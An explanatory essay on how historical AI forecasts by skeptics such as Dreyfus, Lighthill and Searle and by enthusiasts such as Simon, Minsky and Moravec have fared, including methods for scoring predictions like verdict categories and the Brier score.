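# How Past Predictions by AI Skeptics and Enthusiasts Turned Out

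## What makes a prediction checkable, and how to score it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Its name comes from a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and people have been forecasting its future ever since. Enthusiasts expected machines to match the human mind soon, often by a stated year. Skeptics expected progress to stall, or thought machines would never do certain things. Many of these claims are now old enough to check. Here, "skeptic" and "enthusiast" describe claims, not people, because many people have made both kinds.

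In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Five years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a report for the RAND Corporation that researchers could do "nothing directly" at the time towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think about automata that were not digital. Both were wrong. By 1980 no machine could do all the work a person can. By 2014, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A fair score has to treat the two errors differently, because Simon got a date wrong, while Dreyfus denied that something was possible.

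### Kinds of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if some observation could show it to be false. The familiar kind gives an outcome and usually a date, such as a machine passing the Turing test (a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human) by 2000. A scenario is a conditional prediction. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that mass unemployment will follow once there is a human-level AI that costs little to run and can be copied at will. A plan is a prediction that depends on somebody carrying out a particular project, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. The remaining class, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about obstacles and about the field as a whole. It includes flat claims that AI is impossible, as well as the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody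 will build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

When a prediction can be checked depends on the kind of claim it makes. A prediction that gives a date can be checked on that date, while a plan can fail only if someone tries it. Hanson's scenario cannot be proved wrong until someone has built the machine it describes, and mass unemployment from some other cause would not count for or against it.

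### Getting a test out of a vague claim

Many famous claims come without a test, so whoever scores them has to supply one and is tempted to choose a convenient one. Schopenhauer advised people who want to win arguments to interpret their opponent's thesis broadly and their own narrowly. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend finding the most reasonable version of the claim that could turn out false, and only then asking whether it is true.

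Their first example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence. (One can build such a sentence in any formal system containing arithmetic, and it amounts to "no proof of this sentence exists".) It is hard to see what a machine would have to do, or fail to do, for Lucas to be wrong. So they extract the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This is just about testable, though a determined defender could find "a problem" in almost any system. Bruce Edmonds's argument supports an even weaker claim. He showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but this still allows a program to beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

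The rule of scoring a prediction as it was worded is hard to follow. In their introduction, Armstrong and colleagues say Alan Turing estimated a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, but their list of examples gives his prediction as an AI passing the test by 2000. They also call the Dartmouth predictions very wrong because nobody had completed the listed tasks even by 2014. But the organisers promised only that ten men in one summer could make a "significant advance" on one or more of the tasks, so the prediction should be scored against that far lower bar.

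### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The thing happened on the stated terms | Dreyfus's forecast that the optimism of 1965 would fade |
| Right but with a date error | The thing happened, earlier or later than stated | Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years, which took forty |
| Wrong in substance | Events contradict the claim, or its deadline has passed and the thing has still not happened | A Boeing engineer's remark, about an airliner for ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger one |
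| Not yet decidable | The date lies ahead, or the condition has not come about | Predictions for 2099 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999 |
| Not checkable | No observation would count against the claim | John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 |

Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly as a human does and still understand nothing, so no behaviour could refute his argument. But we can score his side remarks about the AI of the time.

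A prediction that misses its deadline may need to be scored again later, because the event can still happen. In 1990 the chess forecast looked plainly wrong, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, it looked thirty years too early. A single counterexample, by contrast, permanently refutes a prediction that something will never happen. Experience cannot confirm such a prediction, since fifty years without a thinking machine do not show that there will never be one. A theory can sometimes justify a "never", as the conservation of energy does for perpetual-motion machines, but the theory must be as secure as physics.

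Promises without a date have the opposite defect, because there is no point at which they have clearly failed. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "How long do we have to wait?" He then teased the optimists for talking about things that one "cannot prove will not happen". The exchange comes from Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

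A simple tally by side is therefore misleading. Experience can settle a claim that something will never happen only by proving it wrong, so every settled claim of this kind counts as a failure. A skeptic who made a hundred such claims, three of which have been proved wrong, would score zero out of three. Tallies of enthusiasts' forecasts have a similar problem. The forecasts with the shortest deadlines fall due first, so a tally taken before the predicted event happens includes only forecasts that were too early and leaves out those with later deadlines, which are still undecided.

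### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored more finely. A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, things given a 70% chance about seven times in ten, and so on. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy more broadly. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

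Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2%, another gives it 9%, and it happens. The first scores (0.02 − 1)², or 0.9604, and the second scores (0.09 − 1)², or 0.8281. Both did badly, and the first did slightly worse. Suppose the first also gives 2%, and the second 9%, to each of several other events, none of which happens.

| | Always says 2% | Always says 9% |
|---|---|---|
| The event that happens | 0.9604 | 0.8281 |
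| Each event that does not | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Average, 1 happens and 9 do not | 0.0964 | 0.0901 |
| Average, 1 happens and 19 do not | 0.0484 | 0.0491 |

The 9% forecaster scores 0.1323 better than the 2% forecaster on the surprise and 0.0077 worse on each non-event, so the 2% forecaster takes the lead at the eighteenth non-event. Over many such events, forecasting 9% scores better if more than 5.5% of them happen (the midpoint between the two forecasts), and forecasting 2% scores better if fewer do. A single surprise is very weak evidence about which forecaster to trust.

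The score also rewards honesty. If you believe an event has probability *q* and you announce *p*, your expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Your announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when you say what you believe. Calibration alone is a lower standard. A person who gives 5% to each of the twenty events in the last row is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.0475, without knowing which one will happen.

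Brier scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly, because easy questions give everybody low scores and some researchers use Brier's original formula, which runs up to 2. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.146 on the questions resolved at the time in a tournament on AI that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) coincidentally gives the same score for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, and 0.195 for the pooled forecasts of ordinary participants.

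Another problem is that few questions have been settled. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and events that could lead to them. Its later report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, had outcomes for only 38 of 172 questions. To remedy this, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. But questions clear-cut enough to score leave out much of what people want to know, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* stresses.

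The Brier score can't be used for most of the older claims, because the forecasters wrote "will" and gave no probability. Reading "will" as 100% would give every miss a score of 1, and few forecasters can have meant it so literally. The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving a number in 1965, when he called an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century "more probable than not". No such machine was built, so any probability above one half gives a score above 0.25. The other claims without numbers can be judged only by the five verdicts.

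### What distorts a scorecard

People who know how events turned out tend to see the outcome as inevitable and to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues therefore try to judge each claim by what its author could have known at the time. By that standard, the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust in 1955 than Dreyfus's polemic did ten years later, because the proposal came from experienced builders of computers and theories of computing, while Dreyfus was an outsider. Yet Dreyfus turned out to be more accurate. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's report impressive, but admits that he can never know how it would have struck him without knowledge of the next fifty years.

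The score also depends on who does the marking. Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order, with two years' grace on the date. Of the 531 assessments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", for a success rate of 42%. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned had found 102 of 108 predictions right. The volunteers' figure also depends on whether the 58 assessments marked "could not classify" are counted. Without them, the rate rises to 48%.

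Forecasters also change what counts as success. In 1960 Simon expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. In a 1994 interview he maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, remarks that this depends on what counts as "duplicating". Dreyfus later denied ever having called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this denial because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit. Muehlhauser reads the same text more charitably, arguing that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that ran on the hand-written symbols and rules of the day. That reading is worth considering because it rests on what Dreyfus wrote at the time. But it turns his prediction into a claim about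 a method, which has to be scored separately, and it doesn't help defend the sentence about non-digital automata.

People also repeat memorable claims more often than sober ones. Muehlhauser observes that most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, did write in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, but hardly anyone quotes the remark.

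Minsky may never have made a prediction that is widely attributed to him. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied it when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Other problems with the article give good reason to believe him. It opens with the robot Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms and pushing a ramp into place, but Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the project, recalled that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for the reporter. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

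Minsky's denial does not prove that he never made the three-to-eight-year forecast. Muehlhauser had not located a copy of the long rebuttal that Minsky is said to have written, and the earliest source he found for Minsky's more cautious range of "four to 400 years" dates from 1981. Minsky's own 1967 book is a safer source for judging him. In it he was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The web column *This week in The History of AI* still presents the three-to-eight-year forecast as Minsky's "bold claim" and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog", but the forecast should be attributed to *Life* until better evidence turns up.

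Simon did write the sentence, but it is now quoted without its context. The website AGIRecord cites a 1965 book and lists the sentence as a failed prediction with a deadline of 1985. It in fact comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, which puts the deadline at 1980. Right after it, Simon wrote that people would keep their comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. This means people would be relatively better at such work, even if machines were better at everything. In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, so a firm employs fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

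Muehlhauser infers from this context that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. The inference is weak, because comparative advantage concerns which jobs people will hold, not what machines can do. Langlois quotes Simon as expecting the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. A better reason for doubt is Simon's admission in the same essay that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which is hard to reconcile with "any work". Still, the claim about capability failed by its date on any reading. Simon separately forecast that people would move out of routine tasks and into maintenance, design, management and personal service. Looking back from 2002, Langlois judged that this forecast had held up remarkably well.

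## The skeptics' case

Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early argument against AI in his RAND report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He asked how far a digital computer could manage the simple things that children and sometimes animals do, such as playing games, solving easy problems and recognising patterns. He concluded that research had probably come close to a limit already. He spent most of the report trying to explain why, and ended it with a call for non-digital automata.

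### Early success, then stalling

Dreyfus saw a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Five years later Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter, whose program had proved some school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. In machine translation, researchers soon had a working mechanical dictionary, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million on work that mainly showed how complicated syntax and meaning are.

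Early success followed by stalled progress was a less general pattern than Dreyfus made it sound. By his own account, pattern recognition never had an easy early success, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program kept improving until it beat a former Connecticut champion. The remaining evidence, about ten years of work in a few areas, is weak support for a general law.

Two leading researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that anyone who gets a simple system to work is already on the way to a truly intelligent machine.

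Some small early successes do lead to larger ones, though. In the longest contemporary reply to Dreyfus, the MIT researcher Seymour Papert remarked that nobody should measure the Wright brothers' achievement by the twelve seconds their aircraft stayed up. A man in a tree and a man in the first aeroplane are both close to the ground, but more work on aeroplanes keeps taking people higher. People cannot tell from an early success which kind of progress they are making.

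### What people do that programs could not

Dreyfus attributed the stalling to three abilities that he thought people have and digital programs lack, one of which he called fringe consciousness. A chess player in one of Simon's experiments begins by saying, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can hardly have found the undefended piece, a rook, by checking everything. Dreyfus inferred that information from the whole board guides a player's attention without the player considering it piece by piece.

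People can also tell what is essential in a problem. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned proofs in logic by ignoring minor changes to a formula and working only with major ones. But they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves before it started. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight.

The remaining ability is tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. People make the meaning only as exact as the occasion requires. A program that needed exact meanings would face a circular problem, because each word's meaning depends on its context and the context consists of other words.

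Dreyfus admitted that he could set no limit on how closely clever programming might imitate the results of these abilities. So he argued that a program could not take in the information it needed. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at age, jockey and form, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every possibility will never finish, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Another program to pick out the relevant facts would need its own way of telling what is relevant, and so on without end.

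This is a good argument against a program that stores facts as separate items and examines them one at a time, but it is weaker as a comparison with people. Papert (1968) pointed out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that human gamblers overlook things too, so Dreyfus was asking the machine for superhuman intelligence.

Dreyfus's forecasts follow from this analysis. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and expected programs to succeed in two of them.

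| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital programs |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal: explicit rules and manageable calculation | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Success, with more to come |
| Complex formal: explicit rules, but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go, hard theorem proving | Success only to a small extent |
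| Non-formal: the task depends on context that nobody spells out | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |

In his 1965 report, Dreyfus answered yes for half the table and gave reasons for both his yes and no answers. It was therefore unfair for one reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of Armstrong and colleagues' chapter on Dreyfus, to dismiss him as a stopped clock who says "never" to everything and so is sometimes right.

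### Symbolic programs or digital computers?

Dreyfus contended that machines that could do the non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers". This is false, because large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, run on digital computers and solve riddles and translate natural language.

Dreyfus's claims about symbolic programs have held up much better. Hand-written rules never coped with open-ended language or ordinary scenes, and researchers made their large advances in both after turning to systems that learn from examples. Chess is the main exception. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on fast search and human-written rules for judging positions, so Dreyfus was too pessimistic about the complex formal area even if he meant only symbolic programs.

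Dreyfus conflated the two claims because he assumed that a machine with discrete states must treat knowledge as a set of discrete, unambiguous facts. His own example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a tank of ion solutions could process information as a brain does, by settling into equilibrium. A digital computer could in principle solve the equations for the tank and get the same result, although no step in its arithmetic would correspond to a step of reasoning. Dreyfus accepted this but set it aside as impractical, because nobody knew the equations for the brain and solving them would take too long.

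Neural networks get around the difficulty because they don't require the brain's equations. A digital computer calculates the activity of many simple connected units and adjusts the strength of their connections during training. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer whose "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". Both men expected this to take a new type of machine, but it could be done in software.

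Muehlhauser had expected little from a critique of AI by a philosopher in the tradition of Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's report, he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers hardly answered them and often misrepresented them when they did. That assessment seems right, but his suggestion that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant a computer running hand-written rules is harder to accept. In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, Dreyfus wrote that the digital computer was the kind of machine that could not behave intelligently, and contrasted it with the brain. The tank of ions makes the same contrast. Dreyfus was making a claim about the hardware, and that claim was wrong.

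Papert's reply is rude, but much of it is good. He separated three claims that Dreyfus had mixed: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was near. A limit makes no difference to research until someone says where it is. Dreyfus's evidence of stagnation came largely from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers, which could hardly show what happened next. To show that the limit was near, he kept treating the failure of one method as the failure of all. For example, he wrote as if a computer could find a fact only by going through a list item by item.

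Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Later successes did use far more computing power.

Papert's own picture of the future was less accurate. He thought that intelligence comes from knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so he saw the main obstacles as money and a shortage of talented programmers. He placed at the opposite extreme from Dreyfus the "romantic" who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's neural networks start with random connection strengths and organise themselves in training, so the approach that eventually worked uses the method Papert made fun of and runs on hardware Dreyfus had ruled out.

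### The combinatorial explosion

The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of AI, and he spent two months on the subject. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) found that most researchers were disappointed with the field's progress over the past twenty-five years. Lighthill singled out one general cause, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion", meaning that the number of ways to combine the elements of a problem grows very rapidly as the problem gets bigger.

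Board games show how fast. Papert gives 7 and 30 as plausible averages for the number of legal moves in checkers and chess. A program that examines every sequence of moves then faces these numbers:

| Moves ahead, counting both players | Checkers (7 choices) | Chess (30 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 656 billion |

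A computer that checks a million move sequences a second needs about twelve minutes to look six moves ahead in chess, more than a week to look eight ahead, and almost nineteen years to look ten ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time. This kind of growth is why Lighthill thought better hardware would not rescue automatic theorem proving, where the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages" of more computing power.

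John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. A heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, reduces it by leaving unpromising branches unexplored. He granted that some colleagues had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and called the field "only moderately successful" so far.

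Lighthill had anticipated part of this answer. He wrote that heuristics worked, but only because people had built their own experience of the problem into them, so the intelligence was human and the computer supplied speed. He was impressed by Terry Winograd's program that conversed in English about blocks on a table, but thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider world.

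A machine might instead learn its own heuristics, as Samuel's checkers program already did in a limited way. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion ruled out learning on any useful scale. He thought a program could learn to recognise spoken words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, like the ten digits. He was wrong about this. By the late 1990s, dictation software trained on recorded speech handled tens of thousands of words. Training adjusts a program's numerical settings little by little to fit the examples, so it avoids the explosion, which is an obstacle only to methods that have to search through the combinations.

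Lighthill's forecast about general-purpose AI did better. He reported that people who studied the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Other scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. Lighthill's view proved correct, and he declined to speculate about anything after 2000. He also predicted that AI would split within twenty-five years, with one part joining engineering and the other joining the study of the brain. Researchers on speech, vision and language drifted apart, but AI never dissolved as a field. In Britain, the academic establishment lost confidence in it for almost a decade after the report.

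### Behaviour without understanding

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that nobody can create a mind just by designing a program, however well the machine running it performs. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another. By following the rules, he could give answers as good as a Chinese speaker's and still understand no Chinese. Because a computer running a program does the same thing, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a machine that really thought would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He applied this to any simulation of human thought on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

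In Searle's Chinese room story, the room's answers are perfect from the start, so no machine's behaviour could refute him, and a total failure of AI would not support him. People who think that Searle and the rules together understand Chinese, or that intuitions about a man in a room are a poor guide to programs, disagree with him about philosophy but need not disagree with him about what any machine will do.

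Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions behind the argument:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Symbolic AI will not succeed, because its supporters mistake simple symbol handling for understanding.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

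They counted the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI as correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the one about components. Counting the first two as correct is too generous. Researchers gave up symbolic methods because other methods worked better, which does not show that philosophy helped them. Symbolic AI did fail, but Searle's argument gives no special reason to expect that, because it applies equally to a neural network running on a computer. Dreyfus had predicted the failure fifteen years earlier, with an explanation specific to symbolic programs. Nothing made from brain-like components rivals what programs on ordinary chips can do, but that prediction assumed other things would be equal. They have been far from equal, so strictly the prediction remains open.

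### The case against neural networks

Today's skeptics have to explain why machines that learn will fall short. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that simple networks generalise well to cases like their training examples and badly beyond them, and that reliable reasoning needs built-in machinery for applying rules to variables. He has since extended the argument to language models. In his example, someone trains a simple network to repeat binary numbers that all end in 0, then gives it 1111. A person who had seen the same examples would pick up the rule "copy the input" and answer 1111. The network tends to answer 1110, because its last output unit only ever had to produce 0 in training, and what the other units learned about copying doesn't carry over to it.

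This claim is about a method, and it implies that a neural network without such machinery will keep failing on problems that require applying a familiar rule to unfamiliar cases, however much data it trains on. A fair test needs newly written problems, because the training data, which may cover much of the internet, may include old ones. The tester also has to decide beforehand whether the model may write and run code, because success with code could support Marcus, who has long argued for combining networks with symbolic programs.

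Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are held back by learning from text. People rarely write down what everybody knows about the physical world, for example that a cup on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun estimates that by the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, at roughly 20 million bytes a second. He puts the training text of a large language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, some fifty times less. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and people born blind also learn how objects behave.

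He also makes a separate argument about the way these models write, one word or piece of a word at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that probability is 37% for a hundred pieces and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, so it does not apply to a model that can correct its mistakes.

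LeCun's two arguments lead to different predictions. If text leaves out too much, a model trained only on text will fail on everyday physical situations that nobody has described, whatever its size. Models that also train on images or video can't test this prediction. If errors accumulate, accuracy should collapse as answers get longer, which is easy to measure.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists four mistakes that keep leading people to expect AI too soon. She begins with the first-step fallacy. People also assume that what is easy for them, such as walking through a crowd, will be easy for a machine. They give programs and tests names like "reading comprehension" and then assume that the programs have the abilities named. Finally, they think that intelligence happens only in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body.

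Her argument is mainly a forecast that people who extrapolate from recent successes to a date for human-level AI will usually pick one that is too early. It also implies that a machine with a top score on a test of "reading comprehension" will do much worse on a new test of the same ability. It implies no limit on what machines can do and no date by which they will do it. Milestones that regularly arrived ahead of the forecasts, and scores that carried over to new tests, would be evidence against her.

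## The enthusiasts' case

### General methods

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) rested on the conjecture that people could, at least in principle, describe every part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. There were some grounds for this. Computers already did mathematics that took people years of training, and logic and information theory were making old questions about reasoning precise. As Armstrong and colleagues note, nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder for a machine than this mathematics.

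The organisers wrote that trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, and they wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires. This supports McCarthy's later reply to Lighthill that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. The organisers also put networks of artificial neurons on the agenda.

The Dartmouth proposal was wrong about the main obstacle to machine intelligence. It granted that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but said the "major obstacle" was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had helped design, held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. If a machine that size could think, most of the brain's processing would have to be unnecessary. The networks that now handle language need millions of times as much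 memory. The proposal also conjectured that intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The conclusion about machines has held up better than the premise about description, because today's networks gained their abilities from a training procedure, without anyone precisely describing the abilities themselves.

In November 1957 Simon gave an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), argued that the field could handle only problems with a numerical goal and a known method of calculation. Most of an executive's problems don't fit that description, since someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than a number, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. People handle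 such problems with heuristics, and Simon and Newell thought computers could now do the same.

They admitted that examples were "still very few", but the examples came from unrelated fields. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. There was a fair checkers player, a composer of counterpoint at the University of Illinois, and their own Logic Theorist. From these, and from the speed of research, they drew four forecasts for 1967:

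- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once that it was irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining the words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use those words of humans. That answer at least made the forecasts easier to check, since Simon and Newell could not later claim to have meant "create" in some special sense.

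The chess and theorem forecasts missed their deadline, but Simon always maintained that the music forecast had come true. He told Stewart in an interview (1994, *Herbert A. Simon*) that he had played records of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without telling them what the pieces were. They found the music "aesthetically interesting", and he counted the forecast as fulfilled.

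This is a weaker test than the one Simon set in 1957, which his forecast had failed in 1967. He picked the judges himself, they were not critics, and "interesting" is weaker praise than "considerable aesthetic value". The 1957 address already mentioned a competent judge who had found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so by the standard Simon used in 1994, his forecast had come true before he made it. In the 1990s, trained listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence for real Bach and Chopin. If good imitation counts, the music forecast came true about thirty years late.

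The psychology forecast was wrong in substance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, though sympathetic to the new ideas, had no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. The Center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. Simon accepted this account of the delay, and recalled that most of the younger psychologists in his own department "did not become believers". His co-author, Newell (1972), had a different doubt, writing that psychologists mostly form theories by constructing oppositions, such as nature against nurture.

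The idea that thinking is a kind of computation became commonplace after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. But psychologists could accept that idea without writing their theories as programs, and most theories in social, clinical and developmental psychology are neither programs nor statements about them. Simon conceded in 1994 that one could "quibble about the word *most*". Without that word, the forecast would have been only that some psychologists would write programs, which he and Newell were already doing.

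Simon's excuse for the chess forecast was that he had expected a huge increase in effort, which never came. The excuse is weak, because no amount of effort could have produced a machine as fast as the 1997 chess machine by 1967. A colleague quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembered him defending such predictions as a way to galvanise a field. Although a forecast meant to encourage people is a poor guide to what its author believes, Simon seems to have believed this one. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

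Simon's best evidence for general methods came later, from BACON, a 1970s program that looked for laws in data. It followed two main rules. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. Given the planets' distances from the sun (*D*) and their orbital periods (*P*), BACON found that both rose together and computed *P*/*D*. This still rose with distance, so it divided by *D* again, and the new ratio fell with distance. It then multiplied the two ratios and got *P*²/*D*³, which is the same for every planet. For Jupiter, with the Earth's distance and year as units, the ratios are 11.86/5.20 = 2.28 and 2.28/5.20 = 0.439, and their product is 1.00, as it is for the Earth. This is Kepler's third law, which took him ten years to find. The same rules led BACON to Ohm's law of electrical resistance.

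BACON shows that a few rules of thumb can carry out a step that looks like genius. But people had already chosen the two quantities that mattered and left out everything else about the planets, so it doesn't show that such rules can do the rest. Dreyfus had earlier made the same complaint about Simon's planning program.

Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, reports Simon saying that there were "no discernible limits" to what computers could do, but that a college professor was much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. Simon attributed this to the difficulty of recognising patterns.

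### Hardware growth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Simon's university, had a simpler explanation, that the computers were far too weak. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) he estimated how much power they needed, starting from the retina, the part of the nervous system that engineers could best compare with a program.

The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does about as much computation for its size, matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second. One reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, a blog version of Armstrong and colleagues' chapter on Dartmouth, cited this figure to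 show how far short early computers fell. The IBM 701 did about 16,000 additions a second, roughly one six-billionth of that rate.

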